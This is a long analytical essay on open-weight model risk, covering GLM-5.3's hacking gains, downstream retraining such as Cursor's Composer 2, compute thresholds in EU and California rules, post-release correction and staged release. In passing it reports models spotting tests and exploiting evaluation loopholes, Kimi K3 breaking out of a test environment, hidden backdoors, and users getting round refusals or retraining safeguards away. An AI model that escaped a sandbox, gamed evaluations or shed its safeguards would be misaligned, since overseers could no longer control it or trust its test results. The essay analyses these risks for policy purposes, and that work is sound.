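Z.ai ran most of these tests itself. Its CyberGym score wasn't on the benchmark's public leaderboard on 18 August, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post by the Italian technology company noze. The post also explains that a model taking the test has to produce an input that triggers a bug somebody has already found, not discover a new one. Success depends heavily on how much the model is told about the bug. In the benchmark's original paper, the same model succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most.

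The rise from 77.2% to 84.5% represents about 110 more solved tasks out of 1,507, which is too many to be luck. The lead over Fable 5 is about 10 tasks in a single run, which could easily be luck. The jump in ExploitBench is more important because it tests turning a bug into an attack, where GLM-5.3 remained well behind the best closed models.

There is independent evidence that the model improved overall. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 60 on the version of Artificial Analysis's main index used at the time, up from 53 for GLM-5.2 and close to the 63 of Claude Opus 5. On cyber skill, though, Barry's comparison in October still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

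According to DeepLearning.AI's article, Z.ai did this by applying the recipe it had used for GLM-5.2 to a larger and more varied collection of environments, which are simulated workspaces where a model attempts a task and earns a reward if it succeeds. In one, the model had to find out why a machine-learning pipeline had slowed down, speed it up and prove that the output was still as good. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so AI agents built some. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and then graded the attempts. Its verdicts counted only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

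Z.ai called the cyber gains "emergent", but it had also trained the model on cyber tasks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model's skill at exploiting them then grew much faster than the company had intended. Wallace and colleagues had similarly warned that training for harmless purposes could add dangerous skills as a by-product. A software company that trains an open model to write better code might therefore unintentionally make it better at hacking.

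GLM-5.3 does not refute OpenAI's cyber result, because the two experiments were very different. OpenAI trained a smaller model, gpt-oss, on 264 hacking puzzles. Z.ai gave a model with 753 billion weights a huge amount of practice at long tasks in general, which gpt-oss was bad at. The results probably mean that narrow training adds little to a model that can't yet manage a long task, while broad training can add a lot but costs much more.

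#### Who else could have done it

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights under the MIT licence on 16 June, 59 days before it announced GLM-5.3. Anyone with the weights therefore had a legal right to attempt the same thing, without having to collect the original training data or pay to train on it. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that training for the earlier GLM-5's base model began with a corpus of 27 trillion tokens.

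Holders of the weights lacked the training environments, graders that a model can't easily fool, staff to run the training, and enough chips. Z.ai hasn't said how much computing power it used. The other developers that pretrain models could surely have done this training, since they do the same to their own models. So could a few companies that specialise in training other developers' base models, and probably some government agencies with money and their own hackers. At a rough guess, a few dozen organisations could have done it, out of the thousands that could run the model.

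Public records are consistent with this. Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, but only three fine-tuned versions and 37 that were just compressed. Private versions aren't listed there, but three is very few for one of the strongest open models.

Only Z.ai had to do the further training. It published the GLM-5.3 weights after a short delay for safety work. Axios reported that the company acknowledged it would then have no control over how people modified or used the model. Everyone who downloaded the weights got the skill this training had added, including those who couldn't have trained a much smaller model.

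### Can holders improve on the frontier?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls opposing OpenAI's original plan to be open. He expected AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could copy, so anyone with an open model could have been a frontier laboratory. He finds today's world less frightening because people with an open-weight model "can use it but not improve upon it".

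He can't mean that holders are unable to change a model at all, since the same essay says that anybody can retrain one to hack. Even as a remark about ability, it is hard to reconcile with what Cursor has done. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and in March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large collection of text that was mostly code, then trained it with reinforcement learning on realistic programming jobs. Cursor used chips in three regions and a system that can run hundreds of thousands of isolated practice machines in each cluster.

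| Model (scores in %, as reported by Cursor) | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored higher than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released six weeks earlier. Open-weight models usually lag closed ones by several months, so on this test Cursor had removed most of that lag.

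But CursorBench probably overstates Composer's performance, because Cursor wrote the benchmark from its own engineers' work and trained Composer inside the same software that runs the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, K2.5 scored 65.1% when Cursor ran it, but Moonshot reported 73.0%, which would mean Composer barely improved on K2.5. The Terminal-Bench gain is more convincing, because K2.5 reached only 50.8% even on Moonshot's figures. OpenAI and Anthropic also report higher Terminal-Bench scores for their models than the table shows, 75.1% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for Opus 4.6.

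In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and said that extra pretraining might have got more out of gpt-oss. Cursor tried different amounts of extra pretraining on a small Qwen model and found that the better the model had learned the code, the more it later gained from reinforcement learning. An attacker with Cursor's approach and a good collection of specialist text might therefore go further than OpenAI's researchers did.

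Cursor used the same Kimi base model again for Composer 2.5. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that Composer 2.5 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and first on a set of especially hard software repairs. Cursor therefore led at least one test with a base model it had not pretrained.

Cursor is still not a frontier laboratory in Alexander's sense, because its models are specialists. No company is known to have built the world's best general model from another developer's open weights, and the large advances in general ability have come from companies that pretrain. Cursor's team still sees plenty of room for further training, but thinks its model is probably smaller than closed models of similar ability. To get a bigger base, Cursor would have to pretrain its own or rely on Moonshot or another developer. Alexander is wrong about individual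 skills but, so far, right about the frontier as a whole.

Individual skills may matter more than general capability when estimating what further training adds. Someone worried about cyberattacks, for example, cares whether a holder can bring a model up to the frontier in hacking, even if it still lags in other fields. The lags measured on published models describe what every holder has without further training. A well-funded specialist could shorten the lag in its chosen field, and outsiders would have no benchmark scores showing this.

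Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. If that is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as the base had taken. The premise that holders can change models "for far less than pretraining costs" still holds for removing safeguards and for OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, but in that case it does not hold for Composer 2, the most impressive known example of adding skill.

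### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have mostly used computing power to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a developer. The EU's threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original model, but the European Commission (2025) presents this only as an indicator. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

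People who modify a model often can't find out how much computing power was used to train the original. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

OpenAI's imagined attacker would probably escape. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and $1 million rents about 333,000 chip-hours at $3 each:

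333,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the substitute threshold for the riskiest models, and real training runs fall well short of a chip's maximum speed. Cursor, by contrast, would be far above its threshold if Robinson's estimate is right that it used three times the original model's computing power, since a third is enough. Cursor would only have to document its own changes and training data, unless Kimi K2.5 counts as a model with systemic risk. In that case, Composer 2 would be presumed to have systemic risk too, and Cursor would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

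The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold for now and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It chose a relative threshold because the same extra training takes more computing power on a bigger model, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, and it notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

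In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that when someone else's modification falls below the threshold, the original provider remains responsible for compliance unless the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name. A publisher such as Z.ai could then be answerable for an altered model that it has never seen and can't withdraw.

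California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

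Suppose one company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and another uses 9 × 10²⁵ to improve it. The combined total, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, is above the threshold for a frontier model, although neither company reached it alone. It isn't obvious which company, if either, would count as having trained a frontier model.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for modifiers. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. By the same arithmetic as above, that much training would cost at least $25 million.

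| Rule | Status | Threshold for a modified model |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | In use, not binding | More than a third of the original's training compute |
| EU guidelines, original's compute unknown | In use, not binding | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations with systemic risk, 3.3 × 10²² without |
| California SB 53 | Law | More than 10²⁶ operations in total, original training included |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning on a covered model |

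These thresholds could cover a company like Cursor, but not people who only remove a model's refusals. A test based on what the modified model can do would catch more of the dangerous changes, but applying it would require examining every modified model, and most people who have one never show it to anyone.

Regulators might not know which model a product started from. Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reported. A developer discovered the connection by noticing an internal name in responses from Cursor's service, which outsiders could see only because Cursor sells its model to the public. Moonshot then said, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. A Cursor co-founder promised to be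 clearer about the origins of future models.

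## What can be corrected before release and after it

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models. The restrictions later ended, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026). Anthropic could shut out a whole class of users and let them back in because they all reached the models through a service. In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Moonshot could still close accounts on its own service, but a government that wanted to shut down the downloaded copies would have had to find the people running them.

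The fourth premise is that after release, neither the publisher nor anyone else can reliably find, repair or withdraw the copies. This is true of copies on private servers. But hosting companies and publishers also run copies, so whether a correction reaches a copy depends on where that copy is.

### Which corrections reach which copies

| Correction | Closed service | Third-party host | Self-hosted copy |
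|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a flaw | Yes, for every customer at once | If the host installs the new version | If the holder installs the new version |
| Adding a safeguard | Yes, including filters around the model | If the host adds it | If the holder wants it |
| Cutting off a user | Yes, though the user may come back | The host can, the publisher can't | No |
| Withdrawing the model | Yes | If the host agrees, or a licence or law compels it | No |

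Even with a closed model, the developer cannot correct everything after release. A customer who loses an account can return under another name or buy access through a reseller, and the developer can act only on abuse it notices. But it can keep making changes, and each one applies to everyone who uses the service.

A publisher influences hosts mainly through its licence. According to *GLM-5.3*, on the German site KIberblick, Z.ai's licence for that model lets almost anyone use, change and resell it. The exception is a company that sells access to the model and, with its affiliates, takes in more than $10 billion in twelve months. It must pass a safety review before any commercial use, and Z.ai decides what the review involves. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but none over smaller hosts or a firm like Revolut that runs a model for its own staff. A review before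 launch also does little about flaws found later.

Licences are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the company's licence explicitly prohibited it.

In the summer of 2026, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers on request or in a crisis. The blogger thezvi supports the bill in *AI #179 Part 2* but points out that it applies only to hosted models, since nobody can build such a switch into weights that other people hold.

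Publishers can update some self-hosted copies by replacing the files they have posted. The command for starting a server in Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card gives the model's name on Hugging Face but no version number. With the usual settings, the software checks the site for newer files when it starts, so if Z.ai replaced the files, some servers would download the new ones at their next restart. This wouldn't work for servers without an internet connection, for anyone who had copied the files elsewhere, or for companies that had specified a version, as careful companies do so that their product doesn't change unexpectedly.

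Researchers are also trying to hide marks in a model's weights, or in the text it writes, so that a publisher can recognise a modified copy. Tse and colleagues think these marks can help to trace misuse, although someone who makes an effort can defeat them. Even a mark that survived would not prevent anyone from using the copy.

### A flaw found on day 60

Suppose a publisher releases a model's weights on 1 March. The publisher and 20 other hosts sell access to the model, and 1,000 other parties run copies on their own or rented machines. On 30 April, 60 days later, a researcher discovers that the model writes code with a security hole whenever a certain comment appears in the file.

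The publisher can block that comment on its own service the next day and put a retrained model in place some weeks later. Its customers don't have to do anything. If the publisher keeps logs, it can also search them to find and warn affected customers.

Each host has to switch to the new version itself. Most will probably do so, because their customers would complain otherwise, but a host that runs a compressed copy has to compress the new version and test it first. If 19 of the 20 hosts switch within a month, the last host's customers are still using the flawed version, and some may not know which version they have.

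A company with its own copy also wants the fix, but it has to learn that one exists, and the publisher has no list of holders to notify. If the company fine-tuned the model, it can't just swap in the new weights, because they lack its changes. It has to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model and test the result, which could take weeks. People who have posted modified versions online would have to do the same. Some will have lost interest, and their versions will stay online without the fix.

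Suppose the researcher instead discovers that the model can write working attacks on a controller used in water plants. The publisher and the hosts can respond much as before, by filtering requests or withdrawing the model, but the self-hosted copies change only if their holders update them. This discovery gives most of the 1,000 holders no reason to update, since they never ask about water plants. The few who would like to attack a water plant have a reason to keep the old version. If the publisher deletes the files on day 61, anyone who downloaded them earlier still has them.

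Self-hosted copies are therefore much easier to correct when the flaw hurts the holder than when it hurts someone else. In the water-plant case, the useful fix after day 60 is to repair the controllers.

### Reaching the publishers first

On 28 February, the day before the release in the example, one company had the weights and could have repaired them for everybody. This is the best objection to the fourth premise. Thousands of modified models descend from a small number of base models, so a correction made before release passes to all of them. Someone who wants to prevent a dangerous release needs to reach only the publishers, not thousands of holders.

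Open-weight models were probably three to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2026, so a reasonable count of publishers near the frontier includes companies whose downloadable models are no more than about eight months behind. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Amazon and Alibaba are the six that qualify. Alibaba is included because of its earlier flagships and will no longer qualify if it keeps its best new models closed.

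Three more developers could be added to the six. Tencent has promised to release the weights of Hy4, and Baidu has published the base version of a smaller model in its newest series. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists Meituan among the Chinese developers with models near or above a trillion weights, but size alone doesn't show that a model is close to the frontier. A fair count for early December 2026 is therefore six to nine, which is about the number of leading closed laboratories.

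Five of the six are Chinese and the other is American, so the Chinese and US governments could in principle regulate all of them. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. Because Beijing did not stop DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, he infers that officials did not see those releases as an unacceptable risk.

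### What publishers did in 2026

Several publishers did act before release in the second half of the year:

| Company and model | What it did | Weights, at last report |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | Delayed the weights for two weeks of safety work | Public since 28 August |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced offensive cyber skills | Public since 4 November |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Reduced offensive cyber skills | Promised, no date |
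| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | Kept the weights private | Closed, with smaller Qwen 4 models public |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.4 | Held the weights back for "safety hardening" | Not public on 23 November |

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the best-documented case. Z.ai first let security partners it had vetted test the model in controlled settings, then gave more users access through its online service, and released the weights last. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November that Z.ai also told organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights. Once an organisation fixes a vulnerability, the fix holds even if someone retrains GLM-5.3 to remove its safeguards.

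It is unclear how much else the two weeks achieved, and KIberblick considered it impossible to judge from outside. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic have put lasting limits on their most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use. Z.ai's restriction was temporary. The company could fix anything it discovered in those two weeks, but from 28 August it was in the position of the publisher in the example.

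Reducing a model's dangerous skills has a longer-lasting effect than delaying its release, though how much longer depends on the method. Tse and colleagues consider leaving dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences available, but a model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for instance through a search tool. "Unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model, are far less reliable. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back knowledge these methods had supposedly removed.

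Toning down K3.1 Pro also did not change Kimi K3, the public model it was built from. Anyone with a copy of K3 can still use whatever attack capabilities it had. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that stripping offensive material from training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but that no method could remove the risk completely.

Alibaba's choice is the only one in the table that keeps a flagship correctable indefinitely. The company can repair, restrict or withdraw Qwen4-Max as long as nobody steals the weights. It also gains commercially if users have to pay for access, so its decision is weak evidence that it would give up revenue or market share for safety.

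### China's draft export rule

These companies faced the threat of new regulation. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI. By ChinaTalk's count, the draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. According to KSAT, the bans would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents designed for settings such as defence and critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson also list tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

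For large models in general, the ministries proposed licences. In ChinaTalk's reading, a licence is necessary for exporting the weights and private technical know-how of a model that meets any one of these tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion weights
- the model ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations, whether for overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety or training efficiency

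The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower version of the rule, in which the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", a broad category in Chinese law. Under this version, a developer might avoid the rule by keeping such data out of training.

Even on the broader reading, the two numerical tests miss some of the models that have caused the most concern. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ operations, and the largest training runs used about a fifth of that. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, but its hacking skills led Z.ai to delay a release. The ranking test could cover it, but the ministries haven't chosen which rankings count, and rankings often differ.

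The draft also exempts technology that is already public, and the ministries promise streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source technology. The rule's effect depends on what those procedures involve. If a publisher fills in a form and gets approval the same day, the rule will do little to get problems corrected before release. If officials use the application to have the model tested, China could check most of the world's near-frontier open-weight models before they are released. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may mean the ministry is considering open releases.

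That registration requirement took effect at once, while the rest of the rule was open for comment. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, 19 days later. ChinaTalk had predicted that companies would have a reason to hurry, since any model made public before the rule becomes final stays exempt.

The consultation on the draft rule ran until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Two days after it closed, Ding and Anderson described the rule as a draft and attributed the new Chinese models' weaker cyber skills to it. The draft may therefore have had more effect than the final rule will, though all the companies had other reasons to be careful. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

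The ministry says it worries that non-state actors or others could misuse the technology against infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The October draft fits Webster's guess in August that cyber threats to Chinese interests might lead Beijing to seek more control. He thought dissidents were an unlikely trigger because the state already watches its internet so closely. According to Shivam, foreign customers could still reach Chinese models through websites and online services, so the rule would favour the form of access that lets a developer correct a model after release.

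### Why acting early isn't enough

Someone who relies on the publishers needs all of them to cooperate, because a single release puts a model of that strength on everyone's machines. Özcan and colleagues made this point in 2025. A model that one company considers too dangerous to open, another can publish after minimal evaluation. Suppose six publishers each have a comparably dangerous model, and each holds it back with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that none of them publishes is

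0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

so it is close to an even bet that somebody does. With nine publishers the chance that all hold back falls to 0.39, and publishers have to make the decision again with every new generation of models.

Publishers aren't independent, and the Chinese rule could make five of them act together. That helps if Beijing is cautious. But the American government was promoting open models in the summer of 2026. Thezvi quotes a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had met several laboratories to discuss how American open models could catch up with China's. If China restricted its publishers, American companies would have more reason to fill the gap, and Amazon has shown that at least one can come within about six months of the frontier.

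Early correction also works only on known problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the second International AI Safety Report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before deployment. Tests before release also can't cover what other people will add. A reviewer who looked only at the published GLM-5.2 would have missed the hacking skill that Z.ai later added to make GLM-5.3.

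Tse and colleagues therefore recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and new tests whenever the training, tools or form of release changes materially. This is sensible, and Z.ai, which helped write the recommendation, is among the few companies with the staff to follow it. But it only narrows the gap, because developers can't test for attack methods that haven't been invented yet.

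Decisions about a new model don't affect models already released. Ding and Anderson reported that K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies. People can keep using K3 for as long as they like.

#### Do old copies die out?

Defenders of open weights can reply that hardly anyone wants to run last year's model. New models are better and often cheaper, so users will replace their old copies voluntarily, and a publisher can put its corrections into the next version.

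Users of hosted models seem to move quickly to new releases. On OpenRouter, where a customer can change models by editing one line, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash gained a large share within weeks of its release. People who download models also tend to choose newer ones. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues.

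Other evidence suggests that old models stay in use for years. The most downloaded model on Hugging Face in July 2026 was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model from 2021. Companies build it into search systems and then leave it alone, so it probably overstates how long anyone would keep a large chatbot, which costs a lot to run. DeepSeek-R1 leads downloads among very large models, but that count is cumulative and may reveal little about current use. These figures don't measure how many holders deleted or stopped using an old copy after getting a new one. Nobody seems to have published that data for self-hosted models, and it's hard to see how anyone could collect it.

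There is no data on how quickly holders give up an old model. If half of the remaining holders did so every six months, 1,000 holders would fall to 250 after a year, 62 after two years and about 16 after three. That would be a decent result for the flaw in the programming agent, because the damage shrinks with the number of copies.

Voluntary replacement is much less reassuring for a dangerous skill, because the users who switch are not a random sample. A company that wants better code will move from K3 to K3.1 Pro and not miss the hacking ability. A criminal who used K3 to break into computer systems may find the new version worse at it and keep the old one. Replacement could then remove nearly all the harmless copies and leave the ones that needed correcting. The fourth premise is too pessimistic about ordinary defects, but it still holds in the cases that matter most.

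### Releasing in stages

A publisher can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, but it can delay the release. Özcan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that more capable models be shared more widely only when there is credible evidence that developers can manage the risks. They left the thresholds to future standards.

Tse and colleagues are more specific and sort models into zones:

| Zone | Judgement | Release |
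|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Full weights, with documentation |
| Yellow | Risk tolerable with further measures by publishers and hosting platforms | In stages, or only to vetted users, or through a service while evaluation continues |
| Red | Model crosses a line such as serious help with biological weapons | Suspended until re-evaluation |

Tse and colleagues base a model's zone on its abilities, who could use it, in what settings, and how well society could cope with the harm. The same model might therefore be red today and green once defenders have fixed the systems it can attack. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, they can only suggest measures outside the model. Hosts, download sites and chip suppliers could also limit the harm by checking customers and refusing some of them.

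A stage is useful only if it lasts long enough for testers to find something. Suppose that testers with access find half of a model's serious flaws within 60 days, half of the remainder in the next 60, and so on. After T days they have found

1 − 0.5^(T/60)

of them. Two weeks, the length of Z.ai's delay, would reveal about 15%. Two months would reveal 50% and four months 75%. The 60 days are made up, and expert partners who know where to look may do far better than this. Still, two weeks would be short for anything except the dangers that the developer already suspects.

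Longer stages put the publisher at a greater disadvantage. On some measures, open models trail closed ones by about four months, so a company that waited that long would be publishing a model that its rivals might already have passed. A publisher has little reason to accept this alone, but it would lose much less if it knew all its competitors were waiting too. This is probably the best argument for a common rule. A licence that required the same testing period from every publisher would come close to one, at least within China.

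Developers could also stop before the last stage. Thezvi, who thinks no safeguard can make frontier open weights safe, endorses Neil Chowdhury's suggestion that developers give researchers full access to a model's internals without putting the weights online. That would preserve much of the value for safety research, but not for companies that want to run a model themselves. The weights would also have to stay inside a controlled system, because when Meta let approved researchers download the first Llama, it leaked within about a week.

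## Whether each additional holder adds to the risk

The fifth premise is that what each holder does with its copy affects whether dangerous AI causes serious harm. A hospital that downloads GLM-5.3 to summarise patient notes and a ransomware gang that downloads it each add one to the number of holders. Whether it makes sense to count them equally depends on how the actions of individual holders combine to affect the outcome.

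### Weakest links and best shots

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the main possibilities in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). He imagined a low-lying island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and decides how high to build the sea wall at its end. If three walls are 3, 4 and 10 metres high, the sea comes in over the lowest, so the island has 3 metres of protection and most of the tallest wall is wasted. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link problem. His example of a best-shot problem is a ring of missile batteries defending a city against one incoming missile. A single hit saves everyone, so the city is as safe as its best battery can make it. Economists more often assume that everyone's contributions add up.

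If safety depends on the holder with the weakest safeguards, an additional holder can reduce it or leave it unchanged. If it depends on the holder with the best defenses, an additional holder can improve it or leave it unchanged.

| Outcome set by | What one more holder can do | Example with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest member | Leave things as they are or make them worse | One holder gets help to make a pathogen |
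| The sum | Add its own share | Many holders send fraudulent messages |
| The strongest member | Leave things as they are or make them better | One holder discovers how to detect hidden backdoors |

Opponents of open weights tend to think of harms that one person could cause, such as releasing a pathogen, while supporters tend to think of discoveries that one researcher could make for everyone's benefit. Defending software involves both kinds of problem, because only one person needs to find a flaw but every user has to install the fix.

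Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that a group can take a harmful action even if all its members mean well. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Publishing the result might help others develop defences or might help someone make a weapon. Each scientist judges this independently, and any one of them can make the information public. The most optimistic scientist therefore decides for everyone, and has probably made the biggest error in weighing the benefits and risks.

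Suppose a harmful action has a true value of −3, and each actor estimates that value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. An actor goes ahead only if its estimate is positive, which requires an error above 3 and happens 0.135% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 0.7% with five actors and 74% with a thousand.

Holders of open weights face choices like this when they decide whether to let a model run unsupervised with access to money and the internet. Bostrom and his co-authors proposed that people in this position should consider the others' judgment, for instance by acting only if most of the group would. Six publishers could meet to do that, but thousands of holders who have never heard of one another can't. Many of them read the same published test results, though, so they probably make some of the same errors.

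### One chance in ten thousand

Suppose each actor with a capable model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n actors does so is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

For five laboratories this comes to 0.05%. For 10,000 holders, a number within the plausible range for near-frontier models, it comes to 63%.

If all 10,000 actors hold copies of the same model and only a flaw in its weights can cause the disaster, either every copy has the flaw or none does. The chance of disaster is then 0.01%, the same as for a single actor.

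| What links the actors | 5 actors | 10,000 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each fails independently | 0.05% | 63% |
| They use five base models, and everyone on the same one fails together | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| They all use one base model and fail together | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| One base model, plus a 1 in a million chance of misuse by each actor | 0.01% | 1.0% |

A fine-tuned model, such as a version of Qwen, usually keeps most of the original's knowledge and blind spots, and may keep a hidden backdoor. If the only dangerous faults are inherited ones, ten thousand holders of five base models are no more likely to have a disaster than five laboratories with one model each. But fine-tuning can add a fault that no other copy has, or remove one copy's refusals while another copy keeps them.

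People who hold identical weights can have different intentions, and any one of them might want to hurt somebody. The risk of misuse therefore grows with the number of holders. In the last row, each holder's chance of misusing the model is a hundred times smaller than the chance of a shared flaw, yet with 10,000 holders, misuse accounts for nearly all of the 1% risk.

If copies of a model fail together rather than independently, failures are rarer but larger. If each of 10,000 copies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one in both cases. But when the copies fail together, there is a 99.99% chance that none fails and a 0.01% chance that all of them do. Having all 10,000 fail at once may be far worse than a single failure, especially if the copies can work together.

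Holders are not all alike, although everything above assumes they are. Suppose ten of 10,000 holders each have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster and the others have none. The total risk is 9.6%. Adding another 10,000 harmless holders would not change it, while removing the ten dangerous ones would bring it to zero.

People who want to misuse a model will seek it out, and once the weights are public, a criminal gang can download them whether or not a hospital does. The increase in risk comes from the release, and later well-meaning holders add almost nothing to it. A large number of holders is still a warning sign, because it shows how easily someone who would misuse the model could get it. But the risk of misuse depends on how many people want to do serious harm, can't do it now, and could do it with the model.

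### What attackers have done with open models

The largest reported attack involving an open-weight model began on 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that a Chinese-linked hacking group it calls Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* lists foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American semiconductor, defence and nuclear organisations among the targets. The group used ARTEX, a Chinese AI security-testing tool that ran mainly on a DeepSeek model.

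CrowdStrike estimates that about 140 of the targets were compromised, including some break-ins of which it was only moderately confident, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). It confirmed further activity by the attackers inside nine of the organisations. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese while the agents worked on many targets in parallel. CrowdStrike saw ARTEX issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40. In one break-in the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $4,200 at Kimi K3's hosted input price. DeepSeek's models are generally much cheaper.

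These attacks are weaker evidence for the fifth premise than they first appear. It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid someone for access. If it paid, the group wasn't a holder, and the host could have closed its account. A group with links to the Chinese state might also get a good model whether or not its weights were public. The campaign does show that one operator using an open model can do harm on a scale that used to take a team. The group's first known use of such tools reached 200 organisations.

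Other evidence is weaker. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that state-affiliated and independent Chinese hackers used DeepSeek to more than double their volume of attacks. The entry is an AI-written summary of news coverage and also lists two closed products, Claude Code and ChatGPT, among the tools hackers used. A security consultant told Axios in June that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

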